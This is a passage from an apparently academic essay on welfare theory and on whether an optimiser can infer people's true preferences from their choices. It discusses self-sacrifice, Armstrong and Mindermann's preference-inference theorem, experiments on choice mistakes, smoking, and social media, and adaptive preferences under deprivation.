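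Someone could knowingly choose the life that satisfies fewer of her own desires. Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a woman two lives. In one, she enjoys decadence and wants nothing else, while everyone else is miserable. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes. She can see that the first life would satisfy more of her desires and still choose the second because she is kind.

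This works well for sacrifices with effects that last for years, but it is harder to apply to a single evening. In Heathwood's example, Alice would love to go dancing with her friends but spends Friday night at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. If she stays there willingly all evening, she may seem to be getting what she most wants. Heathwood replies that her desires at the soup kitchen do not determine how good the disco would have been for her. At the disco she might have wanted to hear each song and forgotten about the soup kitchen. If she would instead have spent the whole evening wishing she were serving soup, it is no longer obvious that she made a sacrifice.

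Mariqueo-Russell thinks this misses what some sacrifices are like. Someone who spends a sunny day handing out dull but important leaflets about air pollution may feel that she is acting against her strongest desires at the time. Mariqueo-Russell explains this by denying that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. On this view, someone can act on a desire to help even when their desire to lie in the park is stronger. Depression provides some support for this. One severely depressed man wanted so much to attend his son's wedding that he had electroshock therapy beforehand, but on the day he could not get out of bed. It is hard to believe that he did not really want to go.

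Connie Rosati instead questions Overvold's definition of self-sacrifice. She argues that whether a theory makes self-sacrifice impossible depends on what self-sacrifice is, and that an act can be a self-sacrifice without being against the person's interest. If she is right, the daughter who gives up her career to nurse her father may be making a sacrifice even if nursing him is better for her overall. But optimising her welfare still requires knowing whether nursing him is better for her, and redefining sacrifice does not answer that.

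### Which desires concern one's own life

Overvold's own solution was to count only desires for outcomes that could not occur unless the person existed at the time. The father's sons could go to college whether or not he was alive, so his wish for this would not count. Heathwood objects that this also excludes many hopes people have for their children or their team, and people often seem better off when such hopes come true. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that the test also counts desires it should exclude. Nobody can do his duty without existing, so a man who ruins himself to do his duty has satisfied a desire that, on Overvold's test, counts towards his welfare.

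Parfit describes a theory on which a desire affects a person's welfare only if it is about that person's own life. Suppose an exile wants his children's lives to go well but will never hear from them again. If an avalanche kills one of them, that is terrible, but on this theory it does not make the exile's own life go worse. If he had worked hard to give his children a good start, the result would matter more to his welfare, because he would have failed at something he had tried to do.

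Barrett suggests asking for whose sake a person wants something. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. The two desires can have the same object and strength, so Barrett treats "for whose sake" as a separate feature of a desire, and counts only what people want for their own sake towards their welfare. On this view, the insured father wanted college for his sons' sake, so sending them there did him no good. A parent who says "please wear a helmet for me" may also want her child's safety for her own sake, in which case she is better off if the child stays safe.

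This account would be circular if wanting something for someone's sake just meant wanting it because it is good for her. Barrett answers that a mother can want her son to become virtuous for his sake while believing that virtue would make him worse off. This seems right, and it shows that wanting something for someone's sake is different from wanting it because it is good for them.

This would remove many of the difficult cases, though Barrett does not offer it as a solution to the paradox of desire. A man who loathes himself presumably does not want a bad life for his own sake, and Jeff wants a bad life for the sake of justice. Neither desire would count, so Leo's welfare would be −6. The contradiction would remain only for someone who wanted to be badly off for his own sake, and it is hard to say what he would have in mind.

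### Sympathy and commitment

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, you have sympathy for the victims, and helping them may make you feel better. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Sen suggested defining commitment as choosing an act you believe will be worse for you than another you could have chosen. He thought economists overlook commitment because they assume that whatever a person chooses is best for that person.

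He illustrates the distinction with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair, but admits that he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the apple he would have chosen. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, in which case his choice would have been a poor guide to his welfare.

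Commitment is likely to cause an optimiser more trouble than the paradox of desire, because it is much more common. For example, a government might be deciding whether to pay an allowance to people who give up work to nurse a parent. If officials assume that a daughter who nurses her father has chosen what is best for her, they will conclude that she has lost nothing and needs no compensation. But if she nurses him out of commitment, she may have lost a great deal, and officials cannot tell her motive from her choice alone.

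The officials could find out more by paying a nurse to replace her for a few weeks while she returned to work. They could ask her several times a day, during those weeks and some weeks at home, what she wanted to be doing and how strongly. If she spent her time at work wishing she were with her father, she would probably be right to say that nursing him is no sacrifice. If she hardly thought of him until the evening, and still went back to nurse him when the trial ended, her choice would be good evidence of what she thought she owed him but not of what was best for her.

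## Whether true preferences can be recovered from mistaken choices

Officials who paid for a replacement nurse and asked the daughter what she wanted would learn more than they could from her choice alone, but they would still have to interpret her answers. If she said at her desk that she wanted to be with her father, she might be reporting her strongest desire or a passing feeling of guilt. An optimiser has a definite target only if someone can discover what it is, and economists who purify preferences try to discover it from people's choices. Two AI researchers have proved that choices alone, however many are observed, are not enough to identify a person's preferences.

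### One pattern of behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. They split the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. One is a goal, R, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The other is a planner, p, which turns a goal into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. Let π be the full list of what the person would do in every situation. An explanation fits if

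p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. If a man smokes every evening, for example, at least four explanations fit everything he does.

| His goal | How he plans | What would be best for him |
|---|---|---|
| Relief now and good health later | He gives too much weight to the present | Help with stopping |
| The exact opposite: discomfort now and illness later | He treats every goal as its opposite, then gives too much weight to the present | Discomfort and illness |
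| To do exactly what he does | He always picks the action with the highest score | No change |
| None, since every action scores zero | He would act the same way whatever his goal was | Nothing, since no outcome is better than another |

The second explanation works because its two reversals cancel out. If −p is the planner that treats every goal as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R), so the man buys the same cigarettes under both explanations.

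The fourth planner ignores the goal, so it can be combined with any goal. The person's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any goal. Watching him for longer would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also work out how badly an optimiser could do as a result. Its regret is the difference between the best score it could have achieved, judged by the man's real goal, and the score it does achieve. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the optimiser does, some goal that fits the man's behaviour would give it at least half the largest possible regret. If the largest possible regret is 100 points, the optimiser's regret under that goal would be at least 50.

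This is a worst case. Nobody seriously believes that the smoker wants to be ill, but ruling that out requires evidence or assumptions beyond his behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument goes like this:

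1. Anyone who has an explanation that fits can compute the behaviour from it with one short instruction: apply the planner to the goal. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Anyone who has a description of the behaviour can turn it into one of the absurd explanations by adding a few lines, such as "do this whatever the goal is".
3. So the absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation that fits.
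4. A realistic explanation also has to contain a great deal of information about how far each choice departs from what the person wants. So it is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, which suggests that behaviour alone does not determine those judgements. If the conjecture is right, someone who always preferred the simplest explanation of behaviour would choose an absurd one.

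The reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false. It differs from the realistic one by little more than two minus signs, so favouring simpler explanations gives almost no reason to think that the smoker wants health instead of illness. Penalising explanations that take a long time to compute does not solve the problem. Requiring a simple goal or a simple planner does not solve it either, because the man who wants nothing has the simplest possible goal, and the man who wants to do exactly what he does has a very simple planner.

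### Assumptions that would narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" to infer people's preferences from their choices. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often reach the same judgements.

Fairly weak assumptions rule out the absurd explanations of the smoker's behaviour. If we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, whatever that is, we can exclude the second and fourth planners. If we also assume that people want things like health and company, not merely to do whatever they happen to do, we can exclude the third explanation. But an adviser needs to know whether the smoker gives too much weight to the present or cares little about being healthy at sixty, and these assumptions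 do not settle that.

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume that people make random errors but choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption fails when errors are systematic. If a man smokes every evening against his own judgement, a program that makes this assumption would infer that he values cigarettes very highly.

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried a more flexible approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Their program learned how simulated agents planned, using either some tasks whose goals it was given or a starting assumption that the agents were close to rational. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the approximations this required lost more accuracy than the learning gained. This is progress within the limits of the theorem, since the program still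 needed one of the two assumptions.

We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to call. Perhaps she wants his money and has estimated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that she will lose. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human Alice, we would first have to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob, and we would need separate evidence for that.

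People's statements about themselves are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too. A hedonist who asks the smoker how he feels has to assume that the answers usually reflect the smoker's feelings. That assumption is reasonable, and much of the useful research on mistaken choices depends on a similar one. The studies differ in whether they rely on people's second thoughts, their attempts to restrict themselves, or their reports of happiness.

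### Second thoughts about gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, assume that when people see that their choices conflict with a principle they accept, what they do next is a better guide to what they want than their original choices. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first considered six rules of rational choice. They could accept each rule by having it applied to a later choice, or make that choice themselves. They then chose between gambles with prizes of up to $30, many of which were likely to tempt them to break the rules. Finally, they saw each case where they had broken a rule they had accepted, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

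About 85% of participants accepted each rule, but they broke the rules at least as often as people who had not accepted them. Participants resolved 47% of the 468 violations by changing their choices to fit the rule and 13% by dropping the rule, and left 37% unresolved. The results varied widely between rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Violations corrected to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same choice comes up again | 79% |
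| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A when only A and B are on offer | 78% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% |
| Branch independence | If two gambles share a part, replacing that part in both should not change your choice | 55% |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change your choice | 34% |
| Dominance | Pick the gamble with the better chance of winning more than any given sum | 29% |

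Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each rule, to check that they were not agreeing to anything an experimenter showed them. Only about 10% accepted these opposite rules, and when their choices broke one they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it in 20% of cases.

Dominance was the most popular rule, and anyone who wants more money has a reason to follow it, yet participants left about half of their violations of it unresolved. They probably did not see why the gamble they chose was worse, or were tired of revising, rather than actually preferring it. So an economist can't conclude that a choice reflects what someone really wants just because that person leaves it unchanged.

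*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the same data, allowing for the many choices each participant had made. It found that people corrected violations of the real rule significantly more often than violations of its opposite for only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The researchers then tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online. People who had accepted and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule.

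The effect is therefore real but much smaller than in the laboratory. In the new experiment, 51% of participants also accepted the opposite rule, so many of them had probably misunderstood it or were not paying attention. The reanalysis provides less evidence about consistency because only 5% of the original participants accepted the opposite rule, leaving very few cases to compare.

Independence has been the most disputed of these rules since the 1950s, and it seems to be the one people are least willing to be persuaded to accept. In an online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck with 500 participants, people corrected 31% of their violations of independence and the same share of their violations of its opposite. Bayle and colleagues report that in work by Humphrey and Kruse, people kept breaking the rule even after reading arguments for it. They may reject the rule or find it too complicated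 to apply.

Corrections may not always come from better understanding. In the online experiment, participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. Less reflective people may be quicker to defer to a rule, and *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) remarks that all such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching".

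Small gambles may also be a poor guide to larger decisions. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) asked people about retirement investments and let them reconsider any inconsistent answers. According to the abstract, the 596 Cornell students who took part became more consistent with almost all the principles tested. The investments were hypothetical, but the result suggests that reconsidering can make people more consistent about large decisions as well as small bets.

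Making a person's choices consistent does not by itself show what is good for her. A participant who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A can remove the conflict by reversing any one of the three choices. The choice she reverses is useful evidence if she would reverse the same one on another day. But the office worker might resolve her conflicting snack orders in favour of the apple at two o'clock and the Mars bar at four.

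### Smokers who restrict themselves

Smoking is a practical example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) compares two models that fit the evidence on smoking equally well. In one, the smoker is Becker and Murphy's rational addict, and a tax on cigarettes only makes him worse off. In the other, he plans to quit tomorrow but changes his mind when tomorrow comes, so a tax can make him better off by helping him quit as he had planned. Both smokers buy the same cigarettes, so an economist who saw only their purchases could not tell whether the tax was good for them.

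One way to distinguish a rational addict from a smoker who expects to give in is to offer both the chance to restrict themselves by putting their own money at risk. The rational addict would gain nothing from the offer, but the other smoker might welcome it. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested such an offer with about 2,000 smokers in the Philippines.

One trial offered smokers a savings account in which they would deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They would get the money back if they passed, and it would go to charity if they failed. Of the smokers offered the account, 11% accepted. Those offered it, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests after a year.

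If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 11), a large effect on a small group. The urine tests make this result more credible than a survey would, though Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of a company offering commitment contracts online and that Zinman advised it.

Smokers' willingness to sign the contract is better evidence of a self-control problem than the lasting fall in smoking, because even a rational addict might keep smoking less after a temporary incentive ended. Some might have signed because they were sure they could stop anyway and expected to lose nothing, but comparison with the control group shows that the contract helped some smokers who would otherwise have failed.

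The 89% who refused are harder to interpret. They may have been content to smoke, been too poor to lock money away, or expected to fail and lose their deposit. According to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit. The two figures come from different countries, but the gap suggests that many people who say they want to quit would not risk money on it. An optimiser could reasonably help those who sign, but the experiment does not show that everyone else wants the same help.

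### Whether cigarette taxes make smokers happier

A tax affects every smoker, including those who would have refused a contract. To test whether it makes them better off, Gruber and Mullainathan match changes in cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada to surveys that ask people how happy they are. According to the World Database of Happiness, the Canadian data came from 100,663 people between 1985 and 1998, who described themselves as very unhappy, somewhat unhappy, somewhat happy or very happy.

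Gruber and Mullainathan estimate how likely each person is to smoke and compare likely smokers with everyone else, because comparing happiness before and after a tax rise could mislead if everyone was becoming happier at the time. They find that in both countries higher taxes made likely smokers happier than they would otherwise have been. They take this as evidence for the model in which smokers fail to carry out their plans.

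The comparison removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a good year for the whole economy. But likely smokers may differ from other people in income and education, so something else that happened at the same time as the tax rises could have benefited them more. Some likely smokers do not smoke, and may be happier because a husband or wife has stopped. The average could also hide losses among people who keep smoking and now have less money for everything else.

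The study assumes that happiness is the right standard for smokers. Most of them would probably agree that feeling better counts in favour of a policy, but Maya, who would give up some happiness to be a surgeon, would not accept happiness as the only test. The savings contracts make the result more persuasive. They show that some smokers try to restrict themselves, while the study finds that a policy that makes smoking harder seems to leave likely smokers happier, and the two findings rest on different assumptions.

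### Leaving social media

Experiments with social media can combine several kinds of evidence, because researchers can pay people to stop using a platform and then observe what they do when the payments end. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The main experiment included 1,661 people who would do it for less than $102. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $102 to stay off Facebook in the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

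Those who left gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with family and friends and watched more television alone. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views. Their scores on an index of happiness, life satisfaction and related measures rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person up about four places in a ranking of 100 people.

The median user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for a month, even though giving it up made people slightly happier. Users may have misjudged how they would feel without it. But they may also have wanted Facebook for the news or to keep in touch with friends, and been willing to be a little less happy in exchange.

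Their later behaviour gives some support to the first explanation. After the four weeks, people who had left asked for less money to stay away again, and several weeks later they were using the Facebook app about 22% less than the control group. They had learned what life was like without Facebook and then chose to use it less. But the break may also have weakened a habit, in which case their wants had changed and they were not simply correcting a mistake.

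Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) looked for self-control problems more directly in *Digital Addiction*. They installed an app on the phones of about 2,000 American adults and let some of them limit their own future screen time. Setting limits was voluntary and unpaid, but people who could set them reduced their use of the apps studied by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, but that figure depends on their model of habits and temptation, whereas the 22-minute reduction comes directly from the experiment.

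A later study by Allcott and colleagues, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), used much larger samples of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the weeks before the 2020 US election. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks and others for only the first. Deactivating for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. Either gain would move someone in the middle of a ranking of 100 people up about two places.

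The effects are small, and an election may be an unusually unpleasant time to be on social media, so these results would not justify taking Facebook away from anyone who wanted to keep it. They are more useful to an adviser whose client already suspects she spends too long on it, because the client can try a month without it and decide for herself.

### When everyone would prefer a product not to exist

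In all these experiments, people gave up social media while most of their friends kept it. Someone might be right to stay on a platform her friends use and still wish that none of them used it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this possibility among college students who used TikTok and Instagram.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to receive, for everyone taking part at their university to deactivate together. The answers could affect real payments and accounts, so students had a reason to answer truthfully.

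In a 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that users needed to be paid an average of $59 to stop using TikTok but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to stop. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. They explained this by arguing that popular products can harm people who do not have them. A student without TikTok may miss what her friends are talking about, much as someone without luxury brands may seem to have low status.

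In a working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, the standard measure values the average student's TikTok account at $59 over four weeks. But the average student would pay $28 for all the students, themselves included, to spend those weeks without the platform. The standard measure takes everyone else's use as given, so it counts protection from being left out as a benefit of TikTok, even though students would not need that protection if nobody used it. When Bursztyn and colleagues include the effects on people without accounts, their estimate of the benefit becomes negative for both platforms they studied. They also find that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

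A student who stays on TikTok because other students do is not making a mistake. Like the fishermen who each take a few more fish, she is doing the best she can given what everyone else does. Her preferences are also clear. She would most like everyone to leave, and her second choice is to stay while the others stay. An observer who sees only that she keeps her account will misjudge how good TikTok is for her, because she never had the option of a university without it.

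The right advice depends on why a student overuses TikTok. If she lacks self-control, a time limit might help. If she is in a collective trap, persuading her to leave on her own would make her worse off, and she needs an agreement with her friends or a rule for the whole university. She could have both problems. She may also overestimate how much she would miss the platform if she left on her own, in which case $59 overstates her loss, or be too optimistic about how students would spend their time if it disappeared.

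An experiment could separate these possibilities by paying some students to leave on their own and paying every student in certain residence halls to leave together. If those who left on their own were just as happy as those who left together, and equally reluctant to return, individual error would be the better explanation. If only the students who left together were glad they left, the trap would be the better explanation.

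### Which mistakes people disown

People are most likely to disown a choice when they can easily see what went wrong. In the gambles, the evidence for this is strongest for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, which are among the simplest rules. The cold-water students would probably also disown their choice if they learned that the trial they chose had involved more pain. In such cases an optimiser can correct the mistake with little risk of imposing its own idea of a good life.

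Some people reject a lapse of self-control in advance, by signing a contract or setting a limit. But a smoker who agrees in the morning to lose money if he fails a later test for smoking may regret the contract by evening, and someone has to decide which judgment reflects his true preference. A researcher could ask him repeatedly, both when he was calm and when he craved a cigarette, and let him cancel the contract after a few days' delay. Answers from people who failed the test and lost their money would be especially useful. If most of them would sign again, that would be good evidence that they regard smoking, not the contract, as the mistake.

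People seldom see it as a mistake to put something else ahead of their own happiness. In surveys by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, few students thought it was a mistake to choose something that would make them less happy. A daughter who gives up some happiness to nurse her father would presumably say the same. An optimiser that treats these choices as errors applies a standard the chooser has considered and rejected.

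Violations of independence are harder to classify, because a person who stands by one may either disagree with the rule or misunderstand it. Researchers could test for understanding by paying participants to predict which option the rule requires in new cases. If people who predicted correctly still broke the rule and stood by their choices, that would be strong evidence against treating those choices as mistakes.

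A similar experiment could show whether there is a true preference to recover when choices vary with the context. A researcher could show Ana her two valuations of the mug and ask her to settle on one figure, sometimes while she owned the mug and sometimes while she did not. If she settled on much the same figure each time, an optimiser would have good reason to use it. If she still named a higher price whenever she owned the mug, even after understanding the conflict, there would be no evidence of a single value behind her choices, and an optimiser could report only the range.

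## Whether choices shaped by culture or hardship should count

Ana could see that her two valuations of the mug conflicted, but some people's choices show no such conflict. Meena, a village woman, serves her husband and sons first every day, eats what is left, and thinks this is how a family should eat. She wouldn't call her choice a mistake, so an economist may find no other preference to recover. But she is badly underweight, and an optimiser that follows her choices will leave her that way.

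### The fox and the grapes

*Sour grapes* (Elster, 1982) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If policy should satisfy people's wants, the fox loses nothing by going without, because he doesn't want the grapes. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he could not have them. He calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people's preferences adjust to what is available without their intending it.

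People cope with disappointment in several ways. A clerk who fails to get a promotion might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a false belief. He might come to feel that the top job was never worth having, which is an adaptive preference. Or he might recognise his frustration and deliberately learn to enjoy the leisure that his present job leaves him. Elster calls this last response character planning and associates it with Stoic and Buddhist philosophy.

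Adaptation is an unconscious response to the pain of wanting what one can't have. In character planning, a person acts on a desire about his own desires. The results may differ too. Elster thinks adaptation usually makes people value what is out of reach less, and that it often goes too far, so that they want even less than they could get. Character planning aims to make them value what they have more. But he admits that one can usually tell the two apart only by how the preference formed, and direct evidence of this is rarely available.

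Elster does not claim that contented people with adaptive preferences are badly off. He imagines that the Industrial Revolution raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them, leaving them more frustrated but unwilling to go back. Anyone who only added up satisfaction would have to regret the change, but Elster thinks it could still have been worthwhile because people's wants were more their own. On his account, freeing Meena from her adaptive preference might make her more autonomous but lower her welfare.

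### Sen and Nussbaum on contented deprivation

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, makes a different claim, that people like Meena are badly off however contented they feel. Those who have always had little may know of no alternative or accept the established order as legitimate. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and want only what seems possible, since this spares them constant disappointment. But measures of happiness or satisfied desires will then understate their deprivation. If Meena is content and gets what she wants, neither measure will show that she is underfed.

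Some writers have argued that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in societies where a woman, asked about her own welfare, talks about her family's. Sen replies that hunger and illness are bad for her whether or not she thinks about her welfare separately. He also suggests that unequal arrangements last partly because the people who lose from them accept them. The effects show up in differences in the ratio of women to men, which Sen connects to how much food and medical care women get. He reports about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America but only 93 in India, where the figure ranged from 87 in the state of Haryana to 103 in Kerala.

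Nussbaum adds an example from India. Near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum doesn't think all adaptation is bad. Children who want to fly like birds eventually give up the idea and are probably better off for it. She relies on her list of central capabilities to explain why giving up on flying is harmless and giving up on clean water is not.

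### The widows of Singur

Sen has also used figures on how deprived people describe their health, taken from a survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. For indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6% and zero. Sen's source was Lal and Seal (1949), *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*.

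These figures are weak support for a general claim. They come from one area just after a disaster, and although widowers reported more ill health, the figures don't measure how ill either group was. An exact zero is also suspicious. Perhaps no widow thought her health was indifferent, but relatives may have answered for some of the women, or interviewers may have recorded men's and women's answers differently.

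Later surveys do not show the Singur pattern in how Indian widows and widowers report illness. Agrawal and Keshri (2014), in *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India*, analysed a national survey from 2004 and found that illness was 13% more common among older widows than among older widowers. The widows were much less likely than the widowers to seek treatment for the illnesses they reported. They may have been more willing to report illness than the widows of Singur because, as Bloom (2025) notes, practices that stigmatise widows have declined in many parts of India.

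Evidence about other disadvantaged groups is mixed. In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) used Indian national surveys to test Sen's view that disadvantaged people fail to notice their illnesses. People with little education reported more illness, whereas Sen's view predicts that they would report less. But *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that richer Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although poorer people die younger. Sen has also pointed out that people in Kerala, where life expectancy is high, report far more illness than people in Bihar, where it is low.

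A better test compares what people report with a medical examination of the same people. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, did this for high blood pressure and lung disease and found that self-reports substantially understated both. This supports Sen's view that a person's own account can miss serious illness. But it is not good evidence of adaptation, because high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so even rich people with high expectations may not know they have it.

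### Why cultural origin is not enough

Someone might want to discount Meena's preference simply because she got it from her culture. The trouble is that everyone else's preferences have cultural causes too:

1. Upbringing, custom and the available options help to cause every preference, including a preference for equality.
2. If having such causes disqualified a preference, no preference would count.
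3. An optimiser that counts any preferences therefore needs some other reason to discount Meena's.
4. That reason could be how her preference formed, whether it would survive if she had more options, or whether what she prefers is worth having.

The first three steps seem sound. The fourth is less secure, because someone could combine the reasons or think of another. But most proposals in this debate use at least one of these reasons.

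A useful comparison with Meena is Agnes, who gave up a career in accountancy at thirty to join a strict religious order. She owns nothing, obeys her superior, fasts for long periods and rarely sees her family. An outsider might find her life as restricted as Meena's.

If what matters is how a preference formed, Agnes's has a good claim to count. She knew she would miss her old life and deliberately tried to want less of it. Elster would probably call this character planning, though he adds that a desire to change oneself is not always autonomous. Meena's case is harder. She began eating last as a girl, and unlike the fox she may never have wanted anything else. Her mother may have taught her to eat last, or she may have got used to it to avoid feeling hungry and resentful. Elster says he has no general criterion for when a want is autonomous, so even a full account of Meena's childhood might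 not settle whether hers is.

He does suggest a warning sign, which is that someone reverses her ranking of two things after her options change. If she could compare the two all along, the change gives her no good reason to reverse it. In his example, a farm labourer who moves to the city comes to prefer the mechanised kinds of farming he used to rank lowest. This sign would not help with Meena, because her options have never changed.

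We could instead count a preference only if it would survive wider options. Elster points out that necessity cannot have shaped what a person wants to do if she is free to do it and knows she is free not to. Agnes was free to remain an accountant, and if she can still leave the order, her preference passes this test. The young monk who grew up in a monastery leads much the same life but has not had this chance. Nor has Meena, and an optimiser would have to find out whether she would eat more or go on eating last if she had her own income.

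This test works less well for commitments. Elster notes that some people marry partly so that they cannot leave each other on a whim, while others refuse to marry so that they can be sure love is what keeps them together. No couple can have both assurances. Similarly, if Agnes's order sent its members back to ordinary life every other year, they would know more about the alternatives but would no longer be living the life Agnes chose.

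The remaining option is to judge whether what each woman prefers is worth having. Meena's preference is easy to discount on this basis, because almost every account of a good life includes adequate food. But John Finnis, who lists religion among the basic goods, could think Agnes has chosen well, while someone whose list emphasises family and autonomy might think she is wasting her life. These lists have cultural causes too, which doesn't make them wrong, but Agnes can say the same about her faith.

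### Accepting less as part of a bargain

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development, warns against assuming that poor women have adapted to their situation. A woman may think it unfair that she gets less food, but accept it because she needs her husband's support and correctly sees that her options are bad.

Sen's own model of the household shows how hard it is to tell. He adapts a theory of bargaining by the mathematician John Nash, in which what each person gets depends partly on how they would fare if cooperation broke down. Suppose a couple have 10 units of food to divide, with h for him and w for her, and could get d_h and d_w on their own. In the simplest version of Nash's theory, they choose the division that maximises

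(h − d_h) × (w − d_w)

If they would do equally well apart, each gets 5. Sen adds that a woman may get less if she sees her family's welfare as her own, and suggests that we can redo the calculation using what she perceives as her gain. With invented figures, two quite different marriages then lead to the same meal:

| | What he would get alone | What she would get alone | What she counts as her own good | Result |
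|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has nowhere to go | 4 | 0 | Her own food | 7 for him, 3 for her |
| She identifies with her family | 3 | 3 | Her own food plus half of his | 7 for him, 3 for her |

An observer who saw only how much each spouse ate could not tell these marriages apart. The woman with nowhere to go wants more food and would take it if she could. The other woman eats no more than she would on her own, but thinks she is better off because her husband eats well.

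Giving Meena a job would not immediately show whether she has nowhere to go or identifies with her family. If the job raised what she could get alone by 2 units, she would eat more in either case, 4 units in the first and 5 in the second. Asking her in private whether the old division was fair would be more informative. The economist Bina Agarwal has argued against Sen that many women who seem to accept such arrangements secretly resist them, for example by hiding money from their husbands. An optimiser that discounted such a woman's preferences as adaptive would be ignoring someone who understands what is wrong with her situation.

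Khader does not think every preference is a shrewd bargain. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she would probably change it under better conditions and after thinking it over. This definition combines all three kinds of reason from step 4. It applies to one preference at a time, so Meena could have an inappropriately adaptive preference about food and still be an excellent judge of her children's schooling. Khader wants development workers to discuss such preferences with the people who have them, because outsiders often misunderstand what a choice is meant to achieve.

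### Defending adaptive preferences

Donald Bruckner thinks philosophers have been too quick to condemn adaptive preferences, such as when people come to want the careers open to them and lose interest in the others, as they often do. A man who can't make a living as a violinist may gradually come to prefer teaching, and it would be odd to discount that preference because he never decided to form it. Bruckner argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that we can identify the rational ones by asking whether the person endorses them on reflection.

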